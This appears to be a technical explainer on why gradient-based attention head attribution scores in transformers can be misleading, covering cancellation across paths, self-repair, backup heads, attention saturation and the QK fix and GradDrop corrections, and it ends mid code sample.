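# Cancellation in gradient-based attention head attribution

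## What does a gradient score for an attention head measure, and where can its terms cancel?

Attention head attribution tries to measure how much each attention head in a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, contributes to the model's output. Large models have thousands of heads, and testing them one at a time takes a separate run for every head and every example. Gradient-based attribution instead uses one backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, to estimate how much each head affects a chosen loss or metric. This estimate, called the head score, is a sum of positive and negative terms. It can be near zero because every term is small or because large terms of opposite sign cancel, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

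### What a head writes, and how to take it away

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. These vectors form the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. What an early layer adds therefore reaches every later layer and the model's last step, which turns the final vector into logits, one raw score for each possible next token.

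Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at the positions it may attend to, and softmax turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one. The head uses the weights to average the value vectors at those positions, and a final matrix maps the average into the residual stream. Each layer has several heads, and Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, write the layer's output as a sum over them. Removing one head therefore means replacing its term with zeros and leaving the others unchanged. They tested this on the encoder of an English-to-French translation model, the half that reads the source sentence. Removing a head changed the BLEU score (a standard measure of translation quality) by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of the encoder's 96 self-attention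 heads. For four of those eight, the score went up. The sign of a head's score will matter because a head can make the output worse as well as better.

Zeros are a crude replacement. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, warns that an ablation can break performance for the boring reason that it throws the model into states it never normally enters. Activation patching replaces the head's output with the output that the same head produces on another prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use pairs such as this one: on the clean prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Jessica", and in the second prompt, the noise prompt, Ashley gives the drink. The researcher runs the clean prompt, overwrites one head's output $n$ with its value from the noise prompt, lets the rest of the model run on and measures how far the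 metric $\mathcal{L}$ has moved:

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}(\text{clean run with } n^{\text{clean}} \text{ replaced by } n^{\text{noise}}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{clean run}).$$

Patching can also start from the corrupted prompt and restore one clean activation, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) do in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Restoring a corrupted run shows which heads are enough to bring the behaviour back, while damaging a clean run shows which heads the behaviour needs. If two heads carry the same information and either one suffices, damaging one changes nothing, but restoring either would repair the answer.

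### The first-order estimate

Each patch costs a forward pass. By Nanda's arithmetic GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, has 1,200 heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all of these effects together. It treats the metric as a linear function of the head's output near its clean value:

$$\hat I(n) = (n^{\text{noise}} - n^{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\Big|_{n = n^{\text{clean}}}$$

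The gradient on the right gives the rate at which the metric changes with each element of the head's output. To get the estimate, we multiply each rate by the actual change in that element and add up the products. A forward pass on each prompt gives the two activations, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives the gradients for every head in the model. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so Nanda estimates that the method reduces compute for GPT-2 XL by a factor of roughly 30,000.

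A linear estimate of a nonlinear model has an error even where no terms cancel. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) expand the effect to second order. The leading error is $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta = n^{\text{noise}} - n^{\text{clean}}$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. They trace most of this error to nonlinearities in the layers after the patched component. The estimate tends to work for small components. Nanda found it good for head outputs in GPT-2 Small and bad for patches of the whole residual stream. But in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between attribution and activation patching (Pearson r = 0.089), and the two disagreed in sign for one type of perturbation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still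 lists whether the first-order approximation is adequate as an open problem, and claims only a partial answer.

The other common head score comes from the mask gate, a multiplier $\xi$ on the head's output that normally equals 1. Setting it to 0 removes the head. Michel and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to this gate, and since the gated output is $\xi n$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi}\Big|_{\xi=1} = n^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}.$$

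Setting $n^{\text{noise}}$ to zero in the AtP formula gives $(0-n)^{\top}\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial n$, which is the same product with a minus sign. The sign flips because the gradient describes turning the gate up, while removal turns it down. Apart from sign, the mask-gate gradient is therefore attribution patching with zero as the replacement value, and terms can cancel in the same ways in both scores.

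The two scores measure different things. A head that only signals "a name comes next" writes much the same output on both prompts about Michael and Jessica, so its AtP score is close to zero. The mask gate score includes everything the head writes, including that signal. Nanda makes this observation about a related score of his, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients and needs no second prompt. He considers the loss of the controlled comparison both a pro and a con.

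### Total effect, direct effect and the meaning of the sign

Activation patching lets everything downstream respond to the altered head, so $I(n)$ is the head's total effect. The direct effect is the part that runs along the residual stream straight to the logits, and one can isolate it by patching the head while holding all later layers at their clean outputs. The indirect effect passes through at least one later layer, as when a later head attends to a different word because of what the first head wrote. Kramár and colleagues treat the total effect as roughly the sum of the two. At any position before the last, a head has no direct effect on the next-token prediction, because the next-token logits come from the final position. Usage varies, and *HydraHead* (2026) calls what ordinary activation patching measures "direct", though it is the total effect as defined here.

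The metric and the kind of replacement determine whether a positive score means that a head supports the right answer. A loss, typically the negative log probability of the right token, falls as the model improves, while a logit difference, the logit of the right token minus that of a chosen wrong one, rises. The table gives the sign of each score for a head that supports the right answer.

| Head score | Metric is a loss | Metric is a logit difference |
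|---|---|---|
| AtP, noise value put into the clean run | + | − |
| AtP, clean value restored in the corrupted run | − | + |
| Mask-gate gradient | − | + |

A head that works against the right answer has the opposite sign in every cell. Such heads also exist outside translation models. GPT-2 Small has two, called Negative Name Movers, which push down the correct name in sentences like the one about Michael and Jessica. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by swapping one name for the other, they detected only one of the two heads using probability as the metric, but both using logit difference. They recommend logit difference partly for this reason.

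### Four sums in one number

Written out in full, a signed head score averaged over $N$ examples looks like this:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{p} \Delta_{x,t,i}\; g_{x,t,i,p}$$

Here $x$ runs over the examples, $t$ over the token positions, $i$ over the elements of the head's output vector and $p$ over the downstream paths from the head to the output. $\Delta$ is the change in one element, and $g$ is the part of that element's gradient that comes through one path. Terms with opposite signs can cancel in each of the four sums.

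Terms can cancel across the elements of a vector. If the change at some position is (2, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the products are +1 and −1, and the score is zero. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because rotating the coordinate axes changes the individual products but not their total. A zero here means that the head's output has moved in a direction that, to first order, does not affect the metric.

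Differences between token positions are more meaningful, because a head may actually make the answer more likely at one token and less likely at another. *The Point of No Return* (2026), which looks for the heads behind deceptive reasoning in language models, sums each head's terms over every token in a sentence, so a head with opposing effects within the sentence could score low. Kramár and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each position separately. How much it matters depends on the task. On the names task, Nanda compared scores per position with scores over all positions and found similar results, which he attributes to each head acting mainly at one source and one destination.

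The sum over paths comes from the backward pass, which adds up the gradients from every route between the head and the output. If a head raises the correct logit directly and a later layer responds by lowering it, the two contributions have opposite signs and offset each other, which is path cancellation. All the sums so far are taken within one example, and patching the head at all positions would also let these influences offset each other, so a low score may accurately reflect a small total effect.

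Averaging over examples has no such counterpart inside a single run. The analyst chooses whether to do it. For example, two heads might have the following signed scores on four examples.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Signed mean | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Head B | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

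By the signed mean, only head B matters, but by the mean of absolute values, head A matters five times as much as B. Both columns are correct if the scores are accurate, because patching head A would change the loss on each of the four examples by 1 but leave their average loss unchanged. Head A's signed mean is zero because of averaging cancellation, which Michel and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues both prevent by taking each example's absolute value before averaging. This doesn't help with contributions that cancel within an example, because they cancel before the absolute value is taken. Contributions of +3 along one path and −3 along another would enter the table as 0, and no later processing of the columns could recover them.

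### Pruning and localisation

People compute head scores for two purposes, and the same mistake can be cheap for one and expensive for the other.

Localisation means finding the components responsible for a particular behaviour, so the top of the ranking matters. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), for instance, uses attribution patching to pick out the heads that drive particular visual features, and finds that a second method selects largely the same top heads. A head that scores too high does little harm, because the researcher can run activation patching on the leading candidates and discard those with no measured effect. A false negative, which is a head with a large measured effect but a low gradient score, is harder to correct. Finding it would require patching the low-ranked heads as well, and the gradient score was supposed to avoid that extra computation.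 Nanda and Kramár et al. both consider false negatives the more serious error for this reason.

Pruning means removing heads to make a model smaller or faster, starting with those that score lowest. Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10% and could take out up to 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT, a 2018 language model, before performance noticeably suffered. The exact order among the strongest heads matters little for pruning, and keeping a useless head because its score is inflated only wastes some computation. Removing an important head because its score is deflated does harm the model, but the harm shows up in the pruned model's accuracy, which the researcher measures anyway. A head that steadily raises the loss is a good candidate for pruning, whereas it would count as a finding in localisation.

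Pruning and localisation also have different targets. Pruning removes many heads together, and the effect of removing one head alone predicts the combined effect imperfectly. Michel and colleagues found that pruning by the gradient score gave better results than pruning by the measured change in performance when each head was removed singly. In localisation, scores are usually checked against each head's own measured effect, so this result is weak evidence that the gradient score ranks individual heads correctly.

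## Why do a head's effects through different paths offset each other, and when does that make the score wrong?

The backward pass adds together a head's effects through different paths. We can use the chain rule to write these effects as separate terms, which makes it easier to see where opposite signs come from and how they affect the score.

### One term for each set of later layers

Take a head with two layers after it, and let $\delta$ be a small change in what the head adds to the residual stream. The first later layer reads the changed stream and adds a response of its own. To first order this response is $J_1\delta$, where $J_1$ is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input. The second layer then responds to both $\delta$ and $J_1\delta$. If $g$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the final residual stream and $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix,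 the metric changes by

$$g^{\top}(\mathbf{1}+J_2)(\mathbf{1}+J_1)\,\delta \;=\; g^{\top}\delta + g^{\top}J_1\delta + g^{\top}J_2\delta + g^{\top}J_2J_1\delta.$$

The four terms belong to four paths. The first runs straight along the residual stream, the next two pass through one later layer each, and the last passes through both. We can name each path by the set of later layers it passes through, so the direct path is the empty set. Kramár and colleagues write the gradient in this form for any number of layers:

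$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n} = \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_s}{\partial n}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ contains every subset of the layers after the head's own, and each subset defines one path. A path's contribution to the AtP score is its gradient multiplied by the change in the head's output, and the score is the sum of these contributions. A head with ten layers after it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ paths. Most of them probably contribute very little, since Kramár and colleagues expect a typical component's effect to be roughly independent of most layers. If so, the cancellation that matters is between a few large contributions.

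Effects can cancel even within a single layer's term, because each layer has many attention heads and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, a small network of neurons that processes each position separately). If one head responds by raising the correct logit and another by lowering it, the layer's term can be small even though both responses are large. Positions before the last have no direct path, but their indirect paths can still cancel each other.

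### Where the opposing terms come from

Some attention heads lower the logit of a token that earlier layers already favour, a behaviour that McDougall and colleagues (2023) call copy suppression. An earlier head that promotes the same token then raises that token's logit through its direct path to the logits and lowers it through the path that includes the suppressing head.

The Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 Small seem to work in this way. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the names task, using replacement values from prompts in which no name repeats. Patching L10H7 (layer 10, head 7), one of the two Negative Name Movers, raised the logit difference by 1.25, so in the normal run this head works against the right answer. When they first disabled the Name Movers, the heads that write the correct name,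 patching L10H7 instead lowered the logit difference by 0.27. L10H7's harmful effect therefore depends on the Name Movers, as we would expect if it suppresses what they write.

MLP blocks can have a similar effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared the direct effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked token with the total effect of overwriting the layer's output. They used replacement values from 15 other prompts because a single replacement gave noisy results. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although they had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also break the layers after it.

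To find out why, they compared every layer's direct effect before and after removing one attention layer. In one of their examples, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, which they call the Hydra effect. The late MLP blocks, which had been lowering the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where these changes were strongest, they jointly restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers did more of the restoring when the removed layer was early, while for layer 23 the MLP blocks did nearly all of it. At layer 23, a linear fit predicting compensation from direct effect explained 92% of the variance. These results cover one model and whole attention layers, so they don't show whether single heads have strong opposing paths.

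Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed heads one at a time. They ran Pythia-1B, an openly available language model, on a million tokens of its training data, and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They measure self-repair as the gap between what happens to the correct token's logit and what happens to the head's direct effect (DE):

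$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such compensation for many heads in the later layers of several model families. Its size varied greatly between tokens, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. For L20H14 in Pythia-410M, which has large direct effects, they saw no clear relation between the head's direct effect and how much the logit fell when it was removed.

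They also traced some of the repair to single neurons. In Pythia-160M, they removed L10H11, a head just before the last MLP block, and identified the neuron that offset most of the loss on each token. This neuron usually lowered the correct logit before the removal and lowered it less afterwards. The MLP block as a whole nearly always raised the correct logit, so its total effect hid the neuron's opposing effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and none was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens.

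Both studies look for opposition by removing something, whereas Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found it in ordinary forward passes. They compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers on average wrote partly opposite vectors, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite) and as low as −0.4 for some pairs. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. This is good evidence that the earlier layer causes the correction, but weaker evidence about head scores. Two vectors can point in opposite directions without having opposite effects on the metric, because the part that cancels may have nothing to do with the token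 in question. Opposite effects can also occur without this pattern between layers, as in GPT-2, which is one of the two families that lack the pattern but has the Negative Name Movers.

The last source of opposition is layer normalisation. Just before the model computes the logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. With the direct effect measured at the original divisor, Rushing and Nanda write the change in the correct logit as

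$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

A small change in the divisor can have a large effect because it rescales the whole logit. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, even if no later head or neuron compensates. On the tokens where L11H2 in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, $S/S'$ exceeded 1 on about 91% of tokens when the replacement came from other text, and on all of them when the replacement was zero. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they warn against treating the figure as precise.

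The gradient includes this response to first order. Dividing by the stream's length removes any change that only lengthens the stream, so the derivative of the normalisation step omits the part of $\delta$ that points along the stream. In the path formula, $g$ includes this effect and appears in every term, so the final normalisation has no path of its own. The empty-set term therefore differs slightly from the direct effect in the two self-repair studies, which hold the divisor fixed.

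### Opposition in the clean run, and backups that start only after a removal

Self-repair after an ablation could come from two different mechanisms, and only one of them shows up as cancellation in the gradient. McGrath and colleagues separate them with a toy model in which an input $u$ sets a component $x = u$, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x,u).$$

In the first version, which is called erasure, $f = -x$, so the second term removes whatever $x$ writes and $y$ is always zero. The gradient of $y$ with respect to $x$ is $1 - 1 = 0$, which agrees with the ablation, since setting $x$ to zero doesn't change $y$.

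In the second version, $f$ is 0 as long as $x = u$ and jumps to $u$ otherwise, so it acts as a backup that switches on when something has gone wrong with $x$. Setting $x$ to zero again leaves $y$ unchanged, this time at $u$. But if we smooth out the jump so that $f$ stays flat for small changes in $x$, the gradient is 1, and a linear estimate predicts that $y$ will fall by $u$. Because the estimate doesn't account for the backup, it makes $x$ look far more important than patching would, which is a false positive in a search for important heads.

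Large measured self-repair therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large error in the gradient. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds $x$ to a logit while a later one responds with $-0.7x$. Ablating the first component shows $0.7x$ of self-repair. But if the later component always responds in that proportion, the gradient already includes the $-0.7x$, and the linear estimate of $0.3x$ is exact.

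Real models have some of each mechanism. The MLP blocks that McGrath and colleagues studied lower the leading token's logit in the intact model, which resembles erasure. An attention layer that compensates after a removal looks more like a backup, although it could also be responding smoothly to a smaller signal from upstream. The straight line that McGrath and colleagues fitted doesn't settle this, because it compares different prompts, whereas the gradient depends on what happens on one prompt as the change to $x$ grows from zero. The proportional corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found are closer to the relevant test.

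A dormant backup head's own score is also low. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, show how much such heads can matter on the names task. In GPT-2 Small, removing the three main Name Movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from an original value of 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Yet ranking heads by AtP separated the eight backups from the other heads only a little better than chance, scoring 0.650, where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by the measured effect of removing each head singly scored 0.603. Since the exact measurement did no better than the estimate, the linear approximation doesn't explain the poor ranking. Gong and colleagues also prove that a dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect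 in the intact model. Telling them apart requires disturbing something else in the model first, as methods designed to find backups do.

Not all backup heads are dormant, however. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads that behave most like Name Movers had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were working. Disabling the Name Movers did change the effects of other backup heads, raising L10H2's contribution to the logit difference from 0.05 to 0.31 and L11H2's from -0.36 to 0.24.

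### A low total and a badly estimated total

If a head raises the correct logit by 10 along the direct path and lowers it by 10 through later layers, patching the head leaves that logit unchanged, so a score of zero is right.

A small error in one path's estimate can make the score very wrong when the paths almost cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total effect is +1. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −9.9, the score is 0.1, which is 90% too low. If both effects were positive, the same error of 0.9 would give a score of 19.9 instead of 19, which is less than 5% too high.

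We can write this for any two parts. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{dir}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{ind}}$ be the relative errors in the direct and indirect estimates. Treating the total effect as the sum of the two, the relative error in the score is

$$\frac{\hat I - I}{I} = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{dir}}\,I^{\text{dir}} + \varepsilon_{\text{ind}}\,I^{\text{ind}}}{I^{\text{dir}} + I^{\text{ind}}}.$$

If neither part is off by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$, the relative error in the score is at most

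$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{|I^{\text{dir}}| + |I^{\text{ind}}|}{|I^{\text{dir}} + I^{\text{ind}}|}.$$

The fraction on the right is 1 when nothing cancels and 19 in the example. The same bound holds for more than two paths, with the sum of their absolute effects as the numerator and the absolute value of their sum as the denominator. Cancellation magnifies only the difference between the paths' relative errors, because if every path's estimate were 10% too large, the total would also be 10% too large. In practice the errors differ. With a logit difference as the metric and the final divisor held fixed, the direct path is exactly linear, so a linear estimate of it has no error. The indirect paths run through nonlinear parts of later layers, such as attention softmaxes and neuron activation functions, and Kramár and colleagues expect the errors to arise there.

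The size and direction of the error determine whether the result is a false negative. The table shows how the error changes the score in the example, where the true total is 1.

| Indirect effect, as estimated | Indirect estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% too small | −8.1 | 1.9 |
| exact | −9 | 1 |
| 10% too large | −9.9 | 0.1 |
| 11.1% too large | −10 | 0 |
| 20% too large | −10.8 | −0.8 |

Underestimating the indirect part makes the head look more important than it is. A large overestimate reverses the score's sign, but a ranking by absolute value would still put the head near its proper place. The score shrinks to a tenth of the true effect or less only if the overestimate is between 10% and about 12.2%. A slightly different prompt could easily move the head out of this narrow range, and Kramár and colleagues found that this failure tends to depend on the particular pair of prompts.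 But a large model has so many heads and positions that a few may well fall in this range on any given pair.

The error in the example also matters only if the head's total effect is large compared with those of other heads. An effect of 1 is negligible if other heads have effects of around 20, but if most have effects of 0.01, the head is one of the most important in the model and an analyst relying on its low score would overlook it.

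### Total or direct effect as the standard

So far we have judged the score against the total effect, but not everyone accepts total effect as a measure of importance. In the earlier example, one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one takes away $0.7x$. The first component's total effect is $0.3x$, and it would be zero if the later component compensated completely, even if the answer comes from the first component.

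McGrath and colleagues raise this problem for automated searches that remove components in order of total effect. They think that total effect does not fully reflect how the intact network computes, and that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. They leave open whether the layer that has the effect in the intact network is responsible for it, or the components that compensate for that layer's loss. Rushing and Nanda similarly ask whether a head with a high direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for.

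Kramár and colleagues, who use total effect as their ground truth, accept part of the criticism. Total effect gives less weight to a component when later ones would compensate for it, and in the worst case this adds false negatives that their tests don't count. They suggest that their GradDrop method, which drops the gradient through one layer at a time, will probably reduce this problem somewhat. But they doubt that finding heads with high direct effects requires a fast approximation, because computing every component's direct effect is already fast. They also point out that direct effect misses any head that only prepares information for later heads.

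This seems a good argument against replacing total effect with direct effect, and the results of McGrath and colleagues support it, since early layers in their model had large total effects and almost no direct ones. It is a weaker argument that total effect measures importance well. Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so losing a fraction of the measured effect will seldom cause one of those components to be missed. They add that heads near the borderline may still be misclassified, because some heads get much more repair than others.

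The work by Vaidvanathan and colleagues complicates the dispute, because the total effect itself depends on the run in which one measures it. They call the effect of patching a head in the clean run the natural indirect effect, which is the total effect with its sign reversed ("indirect" because the prompt acts on the output through the head). The effect of restoring the head alone in the corrupted run is the pure indirect effect. The difference between them is an interaction:

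$$\text{INT} = Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{restored}) - Y(\text{removed}) + Y(\text{corrupted}),$$

where $Y$ is the metric in each of the four runs. A negative interaction means that the head contributes less when the rest of the model is working normally. L9H9, one of the Name Movers, is an extreme case. Restoring it in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head did, while removing it from the clean run cost only 0.294, which put it in twelfth place. No gradient enters these measurements, so even a perfect estimate of the clean-run effect would rank L9H9 twelfth.

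Looking only at restored heads would create the opposite problem. Nine heads in the names circuit help detect that a name has occurred before. Removing them from the clean run does enough damage that all nine rank among the top 26 of the model's 144 heads. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run has almost no effect, because that prompt contains no repeated name for the other heads to use.

How far the two rankings diverge depends on the prompts. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, their rank correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt merely swapped the names. It was 0.509 with the less similar prompts that have no repeated name, and in GPT-2 Medium it fell to 0.15. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain this with a formula much like the one for the second-order error of AtP:

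$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and $\bar H$ is an average matrix of second derivatives. Both changes are small if the prompts are similar, and $\bar H$ is zero if the rest of the model is linear. The interaction is a property of the model, whereas AtP's second-order error comes from the estimate, so a better estimator will not remove the interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting it rather than removing it, as a sign that a head's importance depends on the state of the rest of the model.

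We should judge a gradient score against the total effect of the patch it approximates. By this standard, a low score for L9H9 on the clean prompt is mostly correct, while a score of 0.1 for a head whose patch has an effect of 1 is an error. Whether L9H9 is important is a separate question, and to answer it we should probably also look at its direct effect and at the corrupted run.

### Saturated attention: another false negative, with another cure

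A gradient score can also be far too low when nothing cancels. Kramár and colleagues found many such cases when they applied AtP to attention heads' queries and keys instead of their outputs. When one position already has almost all the attention weight, the softmax that turns query-key comparisons into attention weights is nearly flat, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large enough change in the query or key would move the attention elsewhere.

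If only one key changes, its attention weight follows a sigmoid curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Suppose the key's comparison score is at 6 on this curve in the clean run, where the weight is 0.998 and the slope is about 0.0025. Patching in the other prompt's key lowers the comparison score by 8, to −2, where the weight is 0.119. The weight drops by 0.88, but the linear estimate of the drop is 8 × 0.0025, or 0.02. The estimate is too small by a factor of more than 40, and cancellation can't be the cause because the estimate has only one term.

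The QK fix recomputes this step exactly. For a query, one combines the query from the noise prompt with the keys from the clean prompt, applies the softmax and compares the resulting attention weights with the clean ones. The gradient takes over only after that:

$$\hat I^{Q}(n) = \left(\text{attn}^{\text{patched}} - \text{attn}^{\text{clean}}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\,\text{attn}}$$

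Keys take more work because every later position can attend to the same key, so one has to compute the change in attention for each of those positions and add up the results. Doing this naively for all keys takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square by using the fact that when one key changes, the attention weights on the other positions stay in the same proportions to one another. For example, if the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the patched key's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the other two must double to 0.4 and 0.2, so the softmax doesn't have to be run again. The whole correction, for all queries and keys, takes less compute than two forward passes.

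The QK fix does not prevent path cancellation, because it corrects the change in the attention weights but still multiplies that change by $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\,\text{attn}$, which sums over all the downstream paths. Separating those paths would not correct for saturation, because every path from a query or key begins with the same flat softmax, so each separate term would be too small. The fix also doesn't change the score of a head's output, which enters the computation after the head's own softmax. Saturation in a later head can still affect that score by making an indirect path look weaker than it is. In the example with +10 and −9, if the gradient missed the indirect path completely, the score would be 10 instead of 1.

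Saturation may be a more common problem than cancellation for queries and keys. Kramár and colleagues tested both corrections on attention components in Pythia-12B, using one prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and another about Beijing. Most of the improvement came from the QK fix. Many of the false negatives were queries and keys whose patches caused large shifts in attention, as would be expected from saturation.

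## How does dropping the gradient through a layer reveal a hidden effect?

Besides the QK fix, Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop, which targets path cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for every layer, dropping the gradient through a different layer each time. If one later layer's response was cancelling out a head's effect, the estimate made without that layer's gradient will be large.

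### One backward pass per layer

Dropping the gradient through a layer means treating what the layer adds to the residual stream as a constant in the backward pass. The gradient still flows along the stream past the layer but not into it, so the estimate for an earlier head leaves out the layer's response to that head. Kramár and colleagues note that this is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value while the head changes. The forward pass is unchanged, so the layer's clean output remains in the stream, whereas deleting the layer would remove it.

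The whole procedure for one pair of prompts has four steps:

1. Run the model on the noise prompt and store each head's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, and store each head's output and the intermediate values that a backward pass needs.
3. For each of the $L$ layers, run a backward pass from the metric with the gradient through that layer's contribution set to zero. Multiply the resulting gradient at each head by the change in the head's output, as in ordinary AtP.
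4. For each head, add up the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and divide by $L-1$.

In terms of paths, the estimate with layer $\ell$ dropped keeps only the paths that avoid $\ell$:

$$\hat I_{\ell}(n) = \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S},\; \ell \notin s} \hat I^{s}(n)$$

Here $\hat I^{s}(n)$ is the part of the AtP score that comes through the set of layers $s$. With two layers after the head, there are four paths. Dropping the first layer removes the path through it alone and the path through both layers. The direct path and the path through the second layer alone remain. The direct path remains whenever the dropped layer comes after the head.

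Dropping a layer that comes before the head changes nothing, because none of the head's paths go through it, so the result is the plain AtP score. Dropping the head's own layer always gives zero, because the head's output enters the stream as part of that layer's contribution. Every head therefore has exactly one estimate that is zero by construction, and this is why the published formula divides by $L-1$:

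$$\hat c_{\text{GD}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_{\ell}(n)\big|\right]$$

The expectation is over prompt pairs. A head that acts only through the direct path has $L-1$ identical estimates and one zero, so dividing by $L-1$ makes its GradDrop score equal its plain score. Dividing by $L$ would make the score slightly too small. The choice of divisor doesn't affect a ranking, since it rescales every head by the same factor, but it matters when we compare GradDrop scores with plain scores or with measured effects.

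The absolute values inside the sum are needed to keep its terms from cancelling. Suppose a head has no direct effect, and the gradient gives +10 for its path through one later layer and −9.9 for its path through another. Dropping the gradient through the first layer leaves −9.9, and dropping it through the second leaves +10. These would nearly cancel in a signed average, but both count when you take absolute values first. The combined score then has no sign, so you can't tell from it whether the head helps or harms the right answer.

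### What it costs and how to implement it

All the backward passes start from the same clean forward pass, so GradDrop adds $L$ backward passes to the cost of AtP. Kramár and colleagues mention that reusing intermediate results reduces this to $(L+1)/2$. To see where this number comes from, consider what changes when we drop layer $\ell$. The backward pass starts at the output and works down, so until it reaches layer $\ell$ it repeats the ordinary pass exactly. Only the $\ell-1$ layers below need new computation. One ordinary pass covers $L$ layers, and the partial passes add $0+1+\dots+(L-1)$ more, which makes

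$$L + \frac{L(L-1)}{2} = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

layer computations, or $(L+1)/2$ full passes. For a 36-layer model that is 18.5 passes instead of 36. Combining GradDrop with the QK fix adds little, because the recomputed attention weights are the same whichever layer we drop, and only the gradient that multiplies them changes.

The extra passes can still take a noticeable share of the time. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), Zhang, Zheng and Wang ranked neurons in the language model Gemma-2-9B with GradDrop, then ran exact patching on selected neurons. This took 2.6 to 3.5 seconds per layer, depending on the task. Patching the neurons with the largest plain AtP scores took 1.3 to 2.6 seconds and left almost the same error.

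The simplest implementation uses a stop-gradient, an operation that passes a value on unchanged in the forward pass and blocks the gradient in the backward pass. In PyTorch, this operation is `detach()`, and the line that adds a layer's contribution to the stream becomes `stream = stream + layer(stream).detach()`. The code detaches only the layer's contribution, because detaching the whole stream would also cut the direct path of every earlier head.

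This version needs a new forward pass for every dropped layer, because the position of the stop-gradient is fixed when the forward pass runs. We can avoid the repetition by attaching a hook to each layer's contribution, a small function that multiplies the gradient by 1 or 0 on its way back:

```python
# In the clean forward pass, for every layer l:
#     out = layer(stream)
#     out.register_hook(lambda grad, l=l: grad * keep[l])
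#     stream = stream + out

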